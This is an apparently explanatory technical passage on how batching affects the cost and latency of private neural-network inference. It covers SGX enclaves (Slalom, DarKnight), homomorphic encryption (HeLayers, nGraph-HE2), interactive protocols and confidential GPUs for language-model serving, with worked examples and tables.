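Newer server processors have enough protected memory to keep the weights unsealed between queries, which removes most of this fixed overhead even for a single image. Chrapek and colleagues still measured an overhead of a few per cent, which seems to come from memory encryption. This overhead grows with the amount of data, so larger batches would probably not remove it.

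### Checking several images at once

Batching can do little to reduce Slalom's time per image, because most of that time goes into masking and checking each image separately. Tramèr and Boneh also tried a version that checks several images together.

The enclave picks a secret random number for each image and adds up the images, each multiplied by its number. It runs the layer once on this sum, then compares the result with the same sum of the GPU's answers. Take the small layer with weights (2, 1) and (1, −3). The images (4, 2) and (1, 5) should give (10, −2) and (7, −14). If the random numbers are 3 and 2, then

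3·(4, 2) + 2·(1, 5) = (14, 16), and the layer turns this into (44, −34)
3·(10, −2) + 2·(7, −14) = (44, −34)

The results match, so one run of the layer has checked both images. The number of multiplications per image is the number of inputs and outputs, plus the layer's own multiplications divided by B. For a dense layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs:

| Images in the batch | Multiplications per image to check the GPU | Multiplications per image to run the layer |
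|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| 8 | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| 32 | 0.53 million | 16.8 million |

Slalom's usual check, which relies on precomputed numbers, takes only 8,192.

The shared check failed in SGX because it used too much memory. The enclave has to run the layer itself, so it needs the weights as well as the inputs and outputs of every image. Tramèr and Boneh found the method effective only for layers that need little memory. In their tests on square matrices with up to 2,048 rows, checking a product was 4 to 8 times as fast as computing it, but both slowed sharply with larger matrices. At four bytes per number, the two matrices and their product take about 50 MB with 2,048 rows and 201 MB with 4,096.

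On the same processor outside SGX, the shared check gave good speedups on whole networks, even though Tramèr and Boneh had not optimised it. It would suit a model that is updated often, because Slalom has to redo its precomputation whenever the weights change.

Running several passes in parallel did not speed up VGG-16 in the enclave, presumably also because of memory, since each pass needs its own. Outside SGX, throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of threads, up to four.

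### DarKnight: several images share one mask

Slalom's enclave must prepare a separate mask for every image. *DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) lets K images share one mask and has GPUs do the multiplications needed to remove it. The enclave mixes the K images and one random vector r into K + 1 masked vectors and sends each to a different GPU. The GPUs multiply these vectors by the weights, and the enclave uses the products to solve for the K results.

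For example, suppose a layer has weights (2, 5), the images are (3, 4) and (1, 2), and r = (10, 6), with all arithmetic modulo 17.

| Sent to | Mixture | Masked vector | GPU's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 1 | first image + r | (13, 10) | 8 |
| GPU 2 | second image + r | (11, 8) | 11 |
| GPU 3 | both images + r | (14, 12) | 3 |

The result for the first image is 3 − 11 = −8, or 9 modulo 17. The result for the second is 3 − 8 = −5, or 12. Both are correct, and the enclave never had to multiply r by the weights. DarKnight uses random coefficients in each mixture and keeps them secret.

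The mask adds one GPU pass per batch, so for a batch of K images the GPUs do (K + 1)/K passes per image. That is 2 for a single image, 1.25 for four and 1.125 for eight. Checking the GPUs' results takes one more masked vector, which lets the enclave compute each result in two ways and compare them.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how the batch size, K, affects DarKnight's speed on an SGX processor with 128 MB of enclave memory. With VGG16, the time for a given number of images fell as K rose to four, then increased because the data no longer fit in that memory. They put the usual range at four to eight images. With K = 4, DarKnight was 15 times as fast as running everything in the enclave and 1.3 times as fast as Slalom's masking. With checking, the extra masked vector took up memory, so K had to fall to three, and DarKnight was 13 times as fast as the enclave and 1.45 times as fast as Slalom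 with its checks. Slalom also needs an offline phase, which DarKnight avoids.

Hashemi and colleagues expect larger batches to help further as protected memory grows, but the mixing may also limit the useful batch size. For a batch of K images, each of the K + 1 masked vectors combines K + 1 vectors, so the mixing takes (K + 1)²/K multiplications per image for each position. This is about 6 for a batch of four and 18 for a batch of sixteen.

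#### GPUs that must not work together

DarKnight gives a weaker guarantee than Slalom. In the example, anyone who sees the data on both GPU 2 and GPU 3 can subtract (11, 8) from (14, 12) and get (3, 4), the first image. To protect K images against M GPUs that pool their data, DarKnight needs K + M + 1 GPUs, including one for checking. Four images need six GPUs if no GPUs pool their data and seven if two might.

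The proof does not cover a host that controls all the GPUs. Hashemi and colleagues suggest renting GPUs in different regions or from different cloud providers, but the data would have to travel between them at every layer. Slalom's masks hide the data even if one host controls everything outside the enclave.

Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram (2020) described an earlier design, also called *DarKnight*, that sent all the masked vectors to a single GPU. It used ordinary decimals and random noise, and they calculated that less than one bit would leak from a one-megapixel image. That figure is hard to accept because every masked vector contains the same noise, so a GPU that holds them all needs only a few coefficients to cancel it. The 2021 design does not depend on this bound.

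### Homomorphic encryption: from one image to 8,192

Under homomorphic encryption, the time a batch saves depends on how images are packed into the slots of a ciphertext. CryptoNets gives each slot to a different image, and LoLa gives all the slots to one image. *HeLayers* (Aharoni, Adir and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that also tries arrangements in between, such as 16 images with 512 slots each, and picks the best one for a given batch size. The paper tests the system on the CryptoNets network for handwritten digits, with ciphertexts of 8,192 slots. The third column is a simple fit to the reported times, with F = 0.55 s and V = 0.005 s.

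| Images in the batch | Measured time of the pass | 0.55 + 0.005·B | Cost per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 s | 0.56 s | 560 ms | 0.7 GB |
| 16 | 0.60 s | 0.63 s | 37 ms | 2.5 GB |
| 64 | 0.95 s | 0.87 s | 15 ms | 6.6 GB |
| 256 | 1.94 s | 1.83 s | 8 ms | 16 GB |
| 1,024 | 5.6 s | 5.7 s | 5.5 ms | 61 GB |
| 4,096 | 21.6 s | 21.0 s | 5.3 ms | 242 GB |
| 8,192 | 41.3 s | 41.5 s | 5.0 ms | 354 GB |

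The batch formula fits every row to within 9%. The first 16 images add almost no time, and the fixed time equals the variable time at about 110 images. Increasing the batch from 1,024 to 8,192 images saves only half a millisecond per image, but the pass takes seven times as long and needs almost six times the memory. Ordinary memory limits the batch size here, because the host computes on ciphertexts outside any enclave.

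Arranging the slots badly can waste far more time than using a small batch. One bad arrangement raised the time for a single image from 0.56 s to 11.1 s.

Larger networks allow less batching. Aharoni and colleagues also ran a version of AlexNet, adapted for homomorphic encryption, on lung CT scans. They tuned it for either the shortest wait for a result or the lowest average time per image.

| Weights | Tuned for | Time of the pass | Cost per image | Memory |
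|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable by the host | Short wait | 182 s | 182 s | 124 GB |
| Readable by the host | Low cost per image | 721 s | 90 s | 568 GB |
| Encrypted | Short wait | 358 s | 358 s | 223 GB |
| Encrypted | Low cost per image | 1,130 s | 283 s | 689 GB |

These times imply batches of eight images with readable weights and four with encrypted ones. Batching eight images halved the average time per image but made the pass take four times as long. Encrypting the weights roughly doubled the time for an image processed alone and tripled the lowest average time per image. The changes to AlexNet lowered its accuracy from 86.1% to 80.6%, with or without encryption.

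#### 1,998 images per second

Software improvements can also reduce the time per image by shortening the whole pass. In *nGraph-HE2*, Boemer, Cammarota and colleagues (2019) ran the CryptoNets network on 4,096 images in 2.05 s, or 0.5 ms per image, using 24 threads on a 112-core server. LoLa took 2.2 s for a single image on a much smaller machine.

Most of the gain came from postponing rescaling, a step that shrinks the numbers in a ciphertext after a multiplication. Rescaling takes about nine times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by a weight. Doing it once per layer, instead of after every multiplication, cut the pass from 243 s to 30 s on one thread.

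Boemer and colleagues also doubled the batch size by storing values from two images in each slot, one in the real part of a complex number and one in the imaginary part. On one thread, a pass over 2,048 images took 2.94 s, compared with 2.79 s for 1,024, so the second 1,024 images added only 0.15 s. This works only if the host never multiplies two ciphertexts, which rules out squaring as an activation function. Their test network therefore used ReLUs, and the user decrypted the values, applied the ReLU and encrypted them again. The intermediate values the user sees can reveal information about the model, and Boemer and colleagues call this arrangement a placeholder for a safer protocol.

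Privately running MobileNetV2, a small network for full-size photographs, on 4,096 images at once took 381 ms per image, but the whole batch took 1,559 s, or 26 minutes. Each image also required 207 MB of traffic between the user and the server, or almost 850 GB for the batch.

As with CryptoNets, all 4,096 images normally have to come from one user, so a clinic producing one image a minute would need almost three days to fill a batch. Enclaves do not have this restriction because they decrypt each user's image separately and can then process the images together.

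### Interactive protocols: fewer round trips per image

Protocols such as Gazelle exchange messages at every non-linear layer. The messages for all the images in a batch can be sent in the same round, so the number of round trips does not grow with batch size. Most of the data does, because every image needs its own masks, shares and garbled tables.

In the two-party system that Huang, Maeng and Suh timed, round trips took 35 s of the time for one ResNet-50 image on a long-distance link. If that delay stays the same while the arithmetic and data grow in proportion to the batch, the cost per image would be

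| Images in the batch | 70 MB/s link | 50 GB/s link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 s | 36 s |
| 10 | 23 s | 4.5 s |
| 100 | 20 s | 1.3 s |

Batching helps most on a fast link between distant parties. On the slow link, the time per image never falls below about 20 s, because each image requires sending 1.3 GB of data, which takes 19 s. Processing 100 images would take more than half an hour.

When a protocol sends homomorphic ciphertexts, batching can also reduce the data sent per image by filling slots that would otherwise be empty. On the digit network, the interactive version of nGraph-HE2 sent 0.03 MB per image during the exchange, compared with 0.5 MB for Gazelle. But nGraph-HE2 lets the user see the intermediate values, which Gazelle hides.

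If the user is one of the two parties, only that user's images can be processed in the same round. Two servers that split the model between them can process images from many users together, because each server holds a share of every image.

### Confidential GPUs: from images to requests

Language-model servers batch requests, and each step produces one token for every request in the batch. When Asad and Grunseid tested vLLM at a batch size of 8, protection added 2.28 ms to each step, making it 50% longer. They project that the overhead will shrink towards 15% at the batch sizes of busy servers. If protection still added 2.28 ms, the unprotected step would have to last about 15 ms for the overhead to be 15%, but they did not test whether the added time stays the same.

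In their measurements on SGLang, the other serving program, the extra time stays fixed in one case but not in another. Dividing the number of simultaneous requests by the throughput gives the average time per step, including time spent on prompts.

| Model | Requests at once | Step without protection | Step with protection | Extra time | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 16 | 13.4 ms | 13.8 ms | 0.39 ms | 1.03 |
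| Nemotron-3-Super | 32 | 16.6 ms | 17.0 ms | 0.40 ms | 1.02 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 64 | 24.3 ms | 24.7 ms | 0.42 ms | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 4.2 ms | 6.4 ms | 2.2 ms | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 4.6 ms | 7.1 ms | 2.4 ms | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 5.7 ms | 9.4 ms | 3.7 ms | 1.64 |

Nemotron fits the batch formula well. Protection adds about 0.4 ms to every step, which is a smaller share of longer steps. Qwen3-8B ran on standard software, where protection stops the program from preparing the next step early. The time lost grows with the batch, probably because preparing a step takes longer with more requests. Throughput was 34% lower at 16 requests and 39% lower at 64, equivalent to each step taking 52% and 64% longer.

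Larger batches still reduce the time per token on the standard software. Increasing the batch from 16 to 64 requests cut that time from 0.40 to 0.15 ms with protection and from 0.26 to 0.09 ms without it. The unprotected time fell by a slightly larger proportion, so the overhead factor rose.

With several GPUs, part of the overhead grows with batch size. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs with tuned software, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. Protection had no measurable effect with up to 8 simultaneous requests. It lowered throughput by 3.4% at 16 requests, 4.8% at 32, and 5.4% at both 64 and 128.

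Encrypting a byte takes the same time at any batch size, but a larger batch sends more bytes between the GPUs, and these transfers take up a larger share of each step. The loss levels off once transfers and arithmetic grow at the same rate. Each figure comes from a single run, and results vary by about two percentage points between runs. Repeated runs at 32 requests gave losses of 2.8% and 3.6% instead of 4.8%.

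### Cost per image and one user's wait

Each user waits for the whole pass, not for their share of it. If images arrive at a steady rate of λ per second and the server waits for a full batch, the first image in the batch waits

(B − 1)/λ + F + V·B

HeLayers takes 5.6 s to process a batch of 1,024 handwritten digits, or 5.5 ms per image. But if one user sends ten images per second, the first image also waits 102 s for the batch to fill.

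A batch can also be too small to give the shortest wait. If ten images arrive per second and the server processes them one at a time, each takes 0.56 s, so the queue grows without end. To keep up, the server must finish each pass by the time the next batch has arrived, which requires at least six images per batch. With six, the first image waits 0.5 s for the others and 0.58 s for the pass, about 1.1 s in total.

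Language-model servers such as vLLM let new requests join at the next step, which avoids the delay of filling a batch, but sharing the GPUs still slows each user down. In the tests of MiniMax-M2.7, a user alone on the unprotected server received about 173 tokens per second, so a 2,048-token answer took about 12 s. With 128 users, each received about 47 tokens per second and waited about 43 s, which is 31 s longer. Protection added less than 3 s more, bringing the wait to about 46 s.
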